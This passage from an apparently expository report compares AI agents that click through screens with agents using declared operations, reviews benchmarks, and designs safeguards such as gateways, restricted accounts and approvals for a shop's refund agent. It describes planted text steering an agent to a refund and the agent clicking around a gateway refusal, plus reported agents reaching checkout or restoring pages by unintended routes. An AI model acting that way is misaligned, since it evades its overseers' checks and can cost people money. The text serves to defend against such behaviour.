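The same problem affects the evidence from phones. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents the Android Debug Bridge, a developer's tool for sending shell commands to a phone. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard benchmark, while the best clicking agent they ran themselves completed 69.3%. On the harder MobileWorld, the figures were 51.9% and 43.2%.

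Gu and colleagues then wrote 45 new kinds of task to show what commands do well. Some require applying one change to many items, such as deleting every installer file in a folder. Others require filtering or adding up records, combining information from several apps, or looking up settings that apps don't show. The command agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks, while the clicking agents completed 22.2% to 33.3%.

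It is reasonable to add these 45 tasks, since other benchmarks contain only what a touchscreen can do. But because the tasks were chosen to favour commands, the results can't show how often people need such tasks. The clicking agents also ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the command agents included Claude Opus 4.7. A stronger clicking agent might have narrowed the gap.

Shell commands on a phone are also very different from declared operations, because the agents could use them to read and change apps' databases directly. In the shop, such a command could mark order 1042 as refunded without sending any money.

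### Adding tools without taking away the mouse

Other studies let the agent use the mouse but also give it commands or tools. They usually test it on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software.

*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 244 of these tasks twice, once with clicks alone and once with both clicks and commands. With commands, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 66.8% to 68.0%, or three more tasks. Kimi K2.5's rose from 53.7% to 54.5% and Seed2.1 Pro's from 55.7% to 59.0%. The commands may not account for all of these small gains, because the agents that had them were also told where the input file was.

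A small model that Shi and colleagues had trained to mix clicks and commands gained far more, from 23.4% to 40.2%. It was much worse at clicking than the others, so it had more room to improve. But the same model gained only 3 points before the training, so agents apparently have to learn when a command is the better choice.

Two studies with MCP tools support this, although at first they seem to disagree. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to the OSWorld benchmark and found that they helped every model. The success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with 15 steps per task, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 40.1% to 43.3% with 50 steps. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and found that tools made several models worse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 61.9% to 48.4%.

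Claude 4 Sonnet scores almost the same with tools in both studies, 43.3% and 43.5%, but its score from clicking alone is 40.1% in one and 47.7% in the other. The same tools therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how well the model clicked without them. Jia and colleagues ran every model in one standard setup, and they warn that this may have affected some scores.

Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to confusion about when to click and when to call a tool. Offering too many tools can also lower an agent's score. Jia and colleagues normally offered only the tools for the application in use, and when they offered Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 at once, its score fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. This is another reason for the owner to give the refund agent a short list of tools.

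The OSWorld-MCP gains share a weakness with the repaired commands. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks and turned 72 of the solutions into tools. Reviewers later removed tools that served only one task, but the rest probably still fit this benchmark better than a developer's tools would fit new work.

### How quickly clicking has improved

In 2025, a strong argument for giving agents tools was that they clicked badly. In *Programming with Pixels* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck tested agents that wrote software through the screen. These agents did far worse than agents that also had suitable APIs, but the gap narrowed with each generation of Claude models.

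Scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, show how far clicking has come. Wei and colleagues collected the figures that developers had published by May 2026:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% |

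OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the best agents today probably score higher. The second column shows the risk of relying on one benchmark, as GUI-Owl does respectably on OSWorld-Verified but very poorly on OpenComputer. Researchers are also starting to test agents on longer tasks. Snorkel AI (2026), which helps to fund the new OSWorld 2.0, describes it as 108 long workflows in web and professional desktop software.

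In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Welleck compared a screen with an API on four tasks from robotics and computer vision, such as navigating a 3D building. They built the software for each task and used the same Gemini Flash model with both interfaces.

| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Navigating by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
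| Marking parts of objects in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The two interfaces scored within 4 points of each other every time, and each scored higher twice. This is good evidence that a current model doesn't lose much by having to click, but weaker evidence about office work. Aggarwal and Welleck gave both interfaces the same operations, so the result couldn't reflect differences in coverage, which caused most of the command failures in the 440-task study. They also designed the screens for these tasks, whereas the owner's agent has to use a twenty-year-old accounting program.

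Aggarwal and Welleck also cite a broader result, that the strongest agents now do at least as well through screens as through APIs. It comes from *ApprenticeBench*, a blog post by NeoCognition (2026), a start-up founded by agent researchers. Aggarwal and Welleck don't report its scores or describe its tasks, so although the result agrees with their own test, it adds little further evidence.

### Time and tokens

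Commands have a clearer advantage in speed. In the 440-task study, GPT-5.4 took an average of 456 seconds per task by clicking and 254 with commands. In OpenComputer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds by clicking and 141 with commands and scripts. The time saved varies a lot. In the 440-task study, the same Claude model saved only 37 seconds per task.

A clicking agent is slower because it usually has to look at the screen after every action or two. This also makes it more expensive, since developers pay for models by the token, a unit of text or image data. The most extreme figures come from Reflex, a vendor whose software generates API endpoints for web applications. It had agents do the same job in one admin panel by clicking and through an API. Its *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* reports 53 steps and 551,000 tokens for the clicking agent, against 8 calls and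 12,000 tokens for the API agent. Clicking took nearly seven times as many steps, and each step used about seven times as many tokens.

The test is relevant because the shop's agent would also use an admin panel. But a single test by a company that benefits from the result is not enough reason to expect a 45-fold saving in general. Adding commands to clicks saves much less, if anything. In the CUA-Universe tests, GPT-5.5 used 595,000 tokens per task with clicks alone and 550,000 with both, while Kimi K2.5 and Seed2.1 Pro used more tokens with both than with clicks alone.

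Shi and colleagues also report that on tasks GPT-5.5 solved both by clicking and with commands, clicking took 1.55 times as many steps. That figure is an average of ratios, which can make a saving look larger than it is. Suppose commands cut one task from 20 steps to 10 and lengthen another from 10 to 20. The total is 30 steps either way, but the ratios of clicking steps to command steps are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

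The program around the model can matter as much as the interface. On AndroidWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $44.92 to run in Claude Code and $9.45 in mini-swe-agent, a simpler program in which it completed slightly more tasks. Gu and colleagues caution that the costs aren't strictly comparable because the two programs reuse earlier text differently. None of these figures includes the cost of writing the operations, which clicking avoids.

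### From covered steps to covered tasks

The studies also produce several coverage figures, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37.6% | Checkpoints that the CLI-Anything commands could satisfy, in 18 applications chosen because they had such commands |
| 14 of 33 | OpenComputer applications that suited text commands |
| 69% | OSWorld tasks in which at least one of 158 tools could save effort |
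| 88.8% and 86.3% | AndroidWorld and MobileWorld tasks that somebody could solve with shell commands alone |

The 69% includes tasks that tools could only partly complete, leaving the agent to click for the rest. The phone figures refer to whole tasks, but they assume nearly unlimited access to the phone. Even with that access, tools couldn't complete some tasks, such as copying a receipt from a photo or reading a shopping-cart total that appeared only inside the app.

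An owner who removes the mouse needs every step of a task to be covered, and small gaps add up quickly. Suppose a ticket takes five steps: read the message, look at the photo, track the parcel, refund the order and email the customer. If each step has a 90% chance of having a declared operation, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If there is an independent 90% chance that a declared operation covers each step, 59% of five-step tasks need no clicks. With ten steps, only 35% need none. For 90% of five-step tasks to need no clicks, the chance for each step would have to be about 98%.

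In practice, gaps, the steps that have no declared operation, aren't independent of each other. If they all fall in the same tasks, perhaps because the courier's website declares no operations and one ticket in ten depends on it entirely, 90% of tasks need no click. If every gap falls in a different task, only 50% do. The owner can find out which case applies by listing the steps of a hundred recent tickets and marking those without an operation.

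Such a list may be encouraging. An agent that only handles damaged parcels may need just four of the admin page's declared operations. The page's coverage looks very poor if every button counts equally, but this agent wouldn't need a missing operation such as changing the shop's logo.

### Why mediation doesn't depend on these scores

Higher success rates are a weak reason to adopt declared operations today. In the best-controlled desktop comparison, agents that clicked did much better than agents that used the existing commands. Commands did better after someone who knew the checks repaired them, and on phones, where agents had a shell and were compared with weaker clicking models. When both interfaces offered the same operations, the results were about equal. Declared operations are usually faster, and they have a real advantage when a job involves hundreds of records. If clicking keeps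 improving, their remaining advantage in success may shrink further.

None of these studies measured what the argument from mediation is about. Their scripts checked the final state after the agent had finished, whereas the gateway has to decide before the money is sent. Even if a clicking agent passed every task in every benchmark, the gateway would still have only clicks and keystrokes to check. If planted text misled this agent, its skill at clicking would make it more likely to complete the wrong refund.

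Pass rates also treat all failures alike. The agent that found no working command for relabelling the FreeCAD objects said so and left the labels unchanged. It gets the same score of zero as an agent that refunds the wrong customer. But a wrong refund loses the shop money, while an agent that reports failure and changes nothing only leaves the ticket for an employee.

Suppose that out of 100 tickets, a clicking agent finishes 90 and an agent limited to declared operations finishes 80. Using the gateway then leaves ten more tickets to handle by hand, perhaps an hour's work. That seems worthwhile if it prevents even one 940-euro refund, but not if the agent only looks up tracking numbers. The benchmark scores help the owner estimate the extra work, but not how much damage a bad action would do.

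## Building operations for applications that expose none

Some tickets will still need an employee because one of the applications involved declares no operations. The owner can sometimes build the missing operation from outside, for example as a script that always clicks through the same steps. The agent then makes a typed call, which the gateway can check much as it checks `refund_order`. But somebody has to maintain the script, and the company that runs the application may object to it.

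### Why an application declares nothing

Some applications have no one left to declare their operations. The developer of an old accounting program, for example, may have stopped updating it years ago, and no one will write an MCP server for it without both the source code and a reason to do so.

Other companies have a public API that covers the early steps of a task but not the step that matters. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a travel site that lets programs look up flights and prices but handles seats, baggage and refunds only through its pages. The pages may call internal services for these steps, but the site doesn't offer outsiders a stable version of those services. Even a good API may require registration or limit the number of requests.

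Some companies want a person to look at the page. Jiang and colleagues mention subscriptions that customers can cancel only by clicking through several pages meant to keep them subscribed. A `cancel_subscription` operation would skip those pages, so the company has little reason to publish one. Advertising also discourages companies from publishing operations. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts Amazon's expected advertising revenue this year at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants who pay to appear higher in search results. Those payments are worth less if an agent does the searching.

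Companies also block agents for security reasons. In October, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer said that some agents move customers' money by using shared passwords and reading the bank's pages, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. The officer called this "not secure", and the bank blocks it where it can.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity involves most of these reasons. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent. Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the agent shops by sending screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using Amazon's site. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it didn't want such agents in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves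 to each site in a short piece of text. Identifying the agent there would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law. A district judge issued a preliminary injunction in March, but a federal appeals court vacated it on 4 August. Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith limited the ruling to the facts in the record and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

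The appeals court turned down another request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then relied more on contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, a day after it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse's users now get a message that an unauthorized agent violates conditions they agreed to (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use a password without seeing it.

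Amazon's suit against Perplexity is still going. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had cut part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

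Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). Amazon cites security and a worse shopping experience, though Smith found its evidence for both weak. Amazon also has its own feature that buys products from other companies' websites. Whatever its motives, Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves seems reasonable, and the shop's owner would probably want the same from agents that visit the shop.

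A script that buys packaging through the owner's own login would resemble Comet in some ways. The August ruling makes a US court less likely to treat such a script as hacking. But the ruling doesn't bind courts in Europe, and the site's terms may still forbid the script. eBay's user agreement, for instance, bans agents that buy for users unless eBay has given permission. The owner should read the terms before spending a week on the code.

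### A browser script behind a typed function

When a site has no suitable API, a web verb can run a browser script. `get_direction`, from Jiang and colleagues' hotel example, uses Playwright to operate Google Maps:

1. It opens the directions page and finds the input boxes.
2. It types the starting point into the first box and the destination into the second.
3. It clicks the element labelled "Driving".
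4. It looks for the first suggested route, pausing for a couple of seconds if the route is slow to appear.
5. It reads the travel time, distance and route from the page and returns them.

Google can break any of these steps without warning. The script finds the distance through the class name `ivN21e`, which looks machine-generated and may change in the next update. If Google added another box above the starting point, the script would type both places into the wrong boxes. Some changes would cause an error, but if the script can't find a route, it returns "N/A" for all three values as though it had finished normally.

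A script that spends money should stop when the page isn't what its author expected. For the packaging supplier, it might look like this:

```
order_boxes(product_id, quantity, max_total_cents):
    open the page for product_id
    set the quantity and press "Add to basket"
    go to the payment page
    stop unless the basket holds only this product and quantity
    stop unless the delivery address is the shop's
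    stop unless the total is at most max_total_cents
    press "Continue"
    return the order number and total from the confirmation page
```

The script's author has worked out which of the supplier's two "Continue" buttons charges the card, so neither the agent nor the gateway has to. The gateway checks the arguments, and the script compares them with the page just before paying. But if the supplier starts adding delivery costs after the page that shows the total, every check passes and the shop pays too much. The script can catch this on the confirmation page and refuse further orders until someone has reviewed the problem.

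The supplier's page probably has no idempotency key either. If the connection drops after the last click, the script has to check the order history before retrying.

Jiang and colleagues expect the site's developers, another company or a community of volunteers to maintain these scripts, so that one repair benefits every agent that uses the script. This is a strong argument when thousands of people use a script, but a shop owner who writes one for a small supplier's site will do all the repairs alone. To make scripts last longer, Jiang and colleagues suggest a new HTML attribute, such as `stable-public-locator`, whose value a site would promise to keep through redesigns. That would help, but a site willing to make that promise might also be willing to declare the operation directly.

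Jiang and colleagues' prototype completed all its tasks, but that doesn't show how many of its scripts would still work six months later. They claim only that today's browser automation is a practical way to start, not that it is good enough.

A site can also stop a script unintentionally. Engadget reports that Walmart, which works with Meta on Muse, interrupted the agent with checks meant to confirm that visitors are human. Zillow, a property site, admits that its defences sometimes catch agents it permits. Since 15 September, new sites on Cloudflare have by default blocked agents from pages that carry advertisements. A script could run into the same defences, and writing one to evade them would be a bad idea.

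### Building on files, scripts and service APIs

An accounting program may not need a script that clicks through its interface, because desktop programs keep their work in files, and many can also run scripts or accept requests from other software. *ASIL* describes a system that builds operations on whichever of these gives the most direct access to a program's data. Of the 15 applications it covers, the system operates six through their files, four through a scripting language and five through a service API. The agent receives a structured description of the program's current state and requests actions such as setting a value.

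People still do much of the work. They find a way to access the program, design the tests and write code to handle the program's peculiarities. After people had reviewed a 97-line description of the API of Gitea, a code-hosting program, a language model took 25 seconds to turn the description into one view of the data and two actions.

With these actions, GPT-5.4 completed 81.6% of the 380 tasks, compared with 6.6% by clicking. The 6.6% figure is questionable because the same model passed 59.1% by clicking in the 440-task study. *ASIL*'s tasks are harder, but the model passed only 15% even on a set of 60 easier ones. Only the structured agent received hints, but these probably explain little of the gap between the two methods, since GPT-5.4 passed 29 of 30 tasks with hints and 26 without in a separate check.

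A later comparison without hints is more useful because it tested *ASIL*'s actions against interfaces the applications already had. On 60 tasks in LibreOffice, the new actions beat the office suite's own programming interface by 28 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. On 20 tasks in the diagram editor draw.io, they matched its MCP tools with one model and did worse with another. So if the accounting program already has a decent interface for agents, building a second one may add little.

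GPT-5.4 scored 98.6 on LibreOffice with either files or scripts, but the choice could matter a lot in an accounting program. A script that calls the program's own functions normally triggers its checks, such as a rule against changing last year's accounts. Code that edits the data file directly can skip them all. The action may also be too general for a policy to be applied to it. In one of *ASIL*'s examples, the agent filled in a spreadsheet with a single `modify_file` action, and a gateway would have to examine the contents to determine what the action did.

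Some programs offer no practical way to build operations. *ASIL* excludes closed programs that have hard-to-decode files and no scripting or service interface, and an old accounting program could easily be one of them. Work that depends on how something looks is also difficult. GPT-5.4 fully completed none of 24 hard photo-editing tasks in GIMP.

### Generating the commands automatically

CLI-Anything (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026), whose commands the 440-task study used, has an AI programming agent do most of the building. The agent first finds out what does the work behind the application's windows, how the application stores its data and which existing commands correspond to its buttons. It then writes a separate Python package with commands for the main things a user works on, such as layers in a picture or tracks in a video. It starts with the commands that read data, then adds those that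 change it.

The package has to use the real application to produce the final result. To export a picture from GIMP, for example, it runs GIMP without a window and reports an error if no file appears. Tests then open the exported file, because a program can report success and still produce a broken file. Yang and colleagues accept that some applications will still need screen control, such as those that hide their data or can't run without a window.

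The main weakness is missing commands, as the 440-task study found. Wu and colleagues found the same when they generated new packages with CLI-Anything and tested them on their own 368 tasks. An agent completed only 17.4% of the tasks, and missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures. CLI-Anything competes with Wu and colleagues' own tool, which could have biased their test, but the 440-task study was done by a separate group.

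The tool ANIS came out of a study of how software changes over time. In the study, agents did the same tasks in four releases of each of six applications. Two models each did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. Newer releases often had clearer descriptions and operations closer to what users wanted to do. But even new releases let a program change some settings that it couldn't read back.

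These findings shaped the design of ANIS, but the commands come from the installed application. ANIS collects operations from the application's menus, its registered functions and the objects it lets other programs create. A language model writes a call for each operation, and ANIS runs it. ANIS keeps a command only if its effect remains after ANIS saves and reopens the file. The process takes 17 to 36 hours per application.

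| Interface, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own programming interface | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with ten combined commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

A task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, so an agent that gets one try would do worse. The saving in tokens is more impressive than the small gain in success. ANIS did worse than the native interface in Blender and the design program FreeCAD, where many operations work only after the user has selected or linked the right objects. Accounting software may have the same problem, since posting a refund can depend on which customer and period are open.

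ANIS tries every operation to find out what it does, which is fine for maps and drawings. In a program connected to a bank, a trial might send money, so the owner would have to run ANIS on a disconnected copy. ANIS can also produce thousands of commands, many of which set a single property. These are too small for a policy, as were the operations in the version of the refund that had one per form field. The owner would still need to choose a few commands and write `record_refund` on top of them.

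### Tools that agents learn for themselves

An agent can also build tools from its own experience. SkillWeaver, a research system from 2025, has an agent explore a website, practise tasks and save what worked as short programs. WALT, from the same year, looks for functions a site already offers visitors, such as searching, filtering or posting a comment, and turns them into tools with defined inputs. Both improved agents' results on test websites.

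The ten combined commands in ANIS also come from past requests. When the same sequence of commands appeared in at least three requests, ANIS checked whether those requests shared a goal. If they did, it packaged the sequence as one command and replayed it on a clean file before releasing it.

Learning by exploration is risky on a live site, because an agent that clicks "Continue" to learn what the button does may make a purchase. The agent may also read planted text while exploring and save the result as a tool, and the attack would then outlast the page that contained it. Exploration would also let the model write operations that the gateway trusts, even though the gateway is supposed to control the model.

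The owner can avoid most of this by treating a learned tool as a draft. Jiang and colleagues suggest software that records an agent's clicks and turns them into a function, which a developer can test and maintain. If an employee reads the function, fixes its arguments and pins the approved version, it becomes an ordinary wrapped script that took little effort to write.

### What the script can do with the owner's login

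When the agent calls `order_boxes`, it chooses a product, a quantity and a maximum price, but not where to click. If the script is ordinary code, an instruction planted on the supplier's page to order 500 boxes has no effect on it, because the script doesn't follow instructions written in prose. The text can still reach the agent if the script returns it, so the script should return the order number and total but not the product description. Letting a language model find the button when the page has changed would make the script more durable, but planted text could then influence the click again.

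The owner must also trust the script, because the gateway checks the call but the script determines what the call does. Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the mechanism therefore applies to the script too, with all its page labels and pauses. The script must also treat each argument strictly as data. If `order_boxes` built a web address by pasting in a free-text `product_id`, a misled agent might be able to send the logged-in browser to a different page on the supplier's site.

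The larger risk is that the script runs in the user's logged-in session, where, as with WebMCP, no token limits what it can do. A bug could change the delivery address or the password, and so could a malicious update to a script that a stranger maintains. CLI-Anything's catalogue, CLI-Hub, lets agents find and install command packages themselves. A supervised agent should not have that permission, because it would be choosing which code to trust.

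The owner can reduce the damage in several ways:

- Run the script on a separate machine or account that the agent can't reach, as with the server for the accounting program.
- Block that browser from every site except the supplier's.
- Create a separate supplier account for the script, with a low spending limit if the supplier offers one.
- Pin the script's version and review each update.

Unlike an agent such as Comet's, a script on the shop's own computer doesn't have to send pictures of the account pages to another company. But the bank or supplier may still hold the owner responsible for whatever the script does. JPMorgan's chief financial officer warned that customers who hand over their login details could be liable for an agent's unwanted actions.

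### Will companies publish operations themselves?

The owner would rather not maintain any of these scripts. Jiang and colleagues argue, against two objections, that companies will eventually offer their own operations.

One objection is that typed actions will never cover enough of the web. Proponents concede that coverage will be incomplete at first, but point out that people's varied requests mostly break down into a few common operations, such as searching or updating an account. Sites can start with the operations that are common or consequential and add others if agents bring them business, much as they once improved their pages for human visitors.

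This is convincing for common operations, since a refund agent needs only a handful, however differently customers word their complaints. It is less convincing for consequential operations because companies often don't offer them to agents. Shopify's standard WebMCP tools stop at the checkout, and Delta told reporters that it has no integration for outside agents to book flights through its website.

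The other objection is that companies may lack the time or incentive to offer web verbs, as with public APIs. Jiang and colleagues answer that a verb takes less work to build than an API because it can reuse the steps a visitor already takes. Outsiders can also write the first version, and the company can replace it with an official one if it becomes popular. If a company wants people to see its pages, the verb can prepare each step and let the user confirm the important ones.

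They are right that adding tools can take less work. Cloudflare and Shopify have shown that a platform can add tools to many sites without each site's developers writing them, and CLI-Anything shows that outsiders can do the same for desktop software. But reducing the work doesn't help when the company would rather not have agents at all. Perplexity's agent became popular enough for Amazon to notice, and Amazon sued. Asking the user to confirm a purchase wouldn't solve Amazon's problem either, because the advertisements appear in the search results, and the agent has already done the search by then.

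Companies are divided so far. The Daily Upside lists Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy as welcoming outside agents, while eBay and Kohl's restrict them to varying degrees. Amazon's chief executive said about a year ago that the company expected to work with outside agents eventually. Jiang and colleagues' prediction depends on many people using agents this way, but shopping through agents hasn't become common. OpenAI dropped direct checkout in ChatGPT this year and now has retailers set up their own apps. Tools are spreading faster than evidence that anyone uses them, so it's too early to say that demand will lead companies to build the missing operations.

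The packaging supplier is the most likely to add an operation for the shop. It is a small company that wants orders and has no advertising business to protect, so it may agree if a regular customer asks. The courier might do the same if enough shops ask. The accounting program's developer may no longer exist, and if the program also has no scripting interface and an undocumented file format, the only way to use it is through its windows.

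## Keeping clicks as a fallback without losing the check

An agent that has to use the accounting program through its windows needs a mouse and keyboard. Most agent products allow this as a fallback, using declared operations where they exist and raw GUI actions where they don't. But the agent can use the same mouse to click "Refund" on the shop's admin page, and that click never passes through the gateway.

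### How products choose between calls and clicks

Anthropic's products try the most precise method first. According to Anthropic, Claude in the desktop version of Claude Code uses a connector (an MCP server with a simpler setup) if the user has one for the service. It runs shell commands for jobs that suit them and does browser work through a Chrome extension if the user has installed it. It controls the screen only when none of these apply. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the same order for the command-line version. Claude Cowork, which is meant for office work, tries connectors first, then the browser, and then the screen, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

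ChatGPT's Site tools follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT falls back to ordinary browsing when a page offers no matching tool.

On Android, the declared operations are AppFunctions. For apps that don't have them, Google is developing UI automation, which lets Gemini operate an app's screen without any work from the app's developer. The preview Google announced in February covered selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the US and Korea, on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones. The user can watch the task in a live view and take over at any point, and Gemini is supposed to alert the user before making a purchase.

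Anthropic explains its order mainly by speed and reliability. For example, getting messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. That is a good reason to prefer connectors, but the order isn't a security rule, because it only determines what the agent tries first and doesn't limit what it can do.

Zhu and Cai recommend a similar order but add the condition that the same policy should cover both calls and clicks. OpenAI partly meets this condition because ChatGPT uses the same confirmation rules for site tools and ordinary browsing. But OpenAI describes the safety review before each tool call as an addition to the browser's standard safeguards, so a click seems to get one fewer check than a call, even though clicks are harder to judge.

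### A refused refund and an open admin page

Suppose planted text leads the agent to request a refund of 400 euros, and the gateway refuses with an error. If the agent's developers built it to fall back on the screen whenever a tool fails, it may open the admin page and enter the refund there. It needn't be trying to evade the rule, since it would do the same if the tool were broken. The shop then loses 400 euros, even though the gateway's log shows the refund as blocked.

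*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a run in which an agent stopped using a travel site's visible controls and reached the checkout by another route.

An agent can also do the reverse and use API calls for something that developers offered only on the screen. BookStack, a program for shared documentation, has a button for restoring an earlier version of a page but no API function for it. In an experiment in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), an agent with an administrator's login restored a page anyway by making ordinary edits through the API. The paper treats the case as a sign of a structural risk, not as a measure of how often this happens. It still shows that an agent can sometimes achieve a function's effect even when developers leave that function off the list of declared operations.

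The owner therefore has to start from the effect, here money leaving the shop, and consider every route to it. One simple precaution is to let the agent fall back to clicks only when no declared operation exists for the effect, and never because the gateway has refused one. But a misled agent may ignore that rule, and software that tries to enforce it has to recognize when a series of clicks amounts to a refund. Limiting what the clicks can reach is usually easier.

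### No clicks

The owner could take away the agent's mouse and keyboard, so that every action passes through the gateway. The owner would have to remove the shell too, because a command or script can often do what a click does. An employee would then have to handle every ticket that includes a step no declared operation covers. That may be a few of the damaged-parcel tickets but all of the work in the accounting program.

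One compromise is to let the agent use a mouse on a separate computer that runs only the accounting program and has no access to the admin page or the bank. The agent could still make wrong entries in the accounts, and no gateway would check them, but it couldn't send money. This requires a second machine and someone to review the entries.

### Clicks for reading only

The owner could also let the agent look at applications without changing anything. Claude Code does something like this when Claude controls the screen. Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms in screenshots. In terminals and programming tools, it can also click and scroll, but not type. It can fully control most other applications. Users can't change these levels.

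Anthropic presents the limits partly as a way to steer Claude towards a better tool. Claude can't click in Chrome through screen control, but it can through the Chrome extension, so an owner who wants to limit Claude's clicks on web pages would have to restrict both.

Navigation is the hard part for the shop's agent, which may need only to read a balance or look at a photo but has to click to open the right page. A gateway that receives coordinates can't distinguish that click from one on "Refund". A strict version would allow the agent only screenshots and have a script or an employee open the pages. A looser version would let the agent click freely but make any attempted change fail, which requires one of the methods below.

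Reading also carries some risk, because text planted on the page can influence the agent's next declared call, and the gateway's rules have to be good enough to catch that call. An action in one application can also affect another. Anthropic warns that clicking a link in an email program may open Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Similarly, putting an application on the user's denied list keeps Claude from controlling it directly but not from affecting it indirectly.

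### An account that can't make refunds

The owner can avoid judging each click by giving the agent its own login to the admin page, with permission to view orders and add notes but not to make refunds. The server behind `refund_order` uses a different login, which the agent never receives. If the agent triggers "Refund" with the mouse, the Return key or a script, the shop's own software rejects the request.

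Some products already offer a browser with fewer rights than the user has. ChatGPT's cloud browser doesn't sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task stops if it needs either, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser separate from the user's tabs and logins. Claude's Chrome extension, by contrast, works with the accounts the user is already signed in to. On the owner's computer, those would include an account that can make refunds.

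How well this works depends on the application. Modern admin software often lets the owner create roles with different permissions, but the old accounting program may have one password for everything. Roles can also be too broad. If permission to edit orders includes permission to cancel them, and cancelling an order triggers an automatic refund, the agent can still send money. The owner can check for such gaps by logging in as the agent on a test copy of the shop and trying to send money.

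Where the software supports it, a restricted account is probably the best trade-off among these choices. The check is in the system that performs the effect, so it can cover routes that the owner hasn't thought of. However, the agent can't make even a legitimate refund by clicking, so the owner needs a declared operation for every restricted effect that the agent should be able to produce.

### Approval for each consequential click

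If the agent must be able to make consequential clicks, a person can approve each one. Approvals in Anthropic's screen control are much broader. Claude asks once for each application, and the approval normally lasts for the rest of the session. The prompt warns about applications with broad reach, for example by describing terminal access as equivalent to shell access. But if the owner approves the program that contains the shop's order pages, the approval covers refunding an order as well as looking one up.

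Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, but says this safeguard isn't perfect and advises people not to use screen control to manage financial accounts.

The confirmations in ChatGPT and Gemini are closer to what the shop needs because they concern particular actions, such as a purchase. However, something has to recognize that a click will make a purchase. If a model judges that from the screen, it can miss a "Continue" button that charges the card. A click also has no arguments to show, so the person approving it has to work out its effect from the page. In Hossain and colleagues' study, approvers often missed unsafe requests even when they saw the exact arguments.

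The agent must not be able to answer the approval prompt itself. Claude Code's command-line version leaves its own terminal window out of Claude's screenshots, so Claude never sees the approval prompts there. It also intercepts the Escape key, which a user can press to stop Claude, so that planted text can't get Claude to close a dialog by pressing Escape.

All this takes an employee's attention, and nobody is there to approve anything overnight. Requiring approval seems reasonable for a few large actions a week, such as filing a tax return, but not for forty refunds a day.

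### Tracing a click to the code it runs

A system can also let the agent click and check what each click will do. When someone clicks a button, the application runs code called an event handler, which determines the button's effect regardless of its label. CSAgent, a system by Gong and colleagues, uses these handlers to give clicks a meaning that a policy can refer to.

Most of the work happens before any agent runs:

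1. A text search finds the files in an application's source code that deal with its interface.
2. A language model reads those files, picks out the event handlers and records which button or other element triggers each one.
3. An ordinary code-analysis program traces which other functions each handler calls. A button might turn out to lead to the function that deletes a file.
4. The model sorts the functions into those that are harmless, those that are safe under certain conditions and those that always need the user's authorization.
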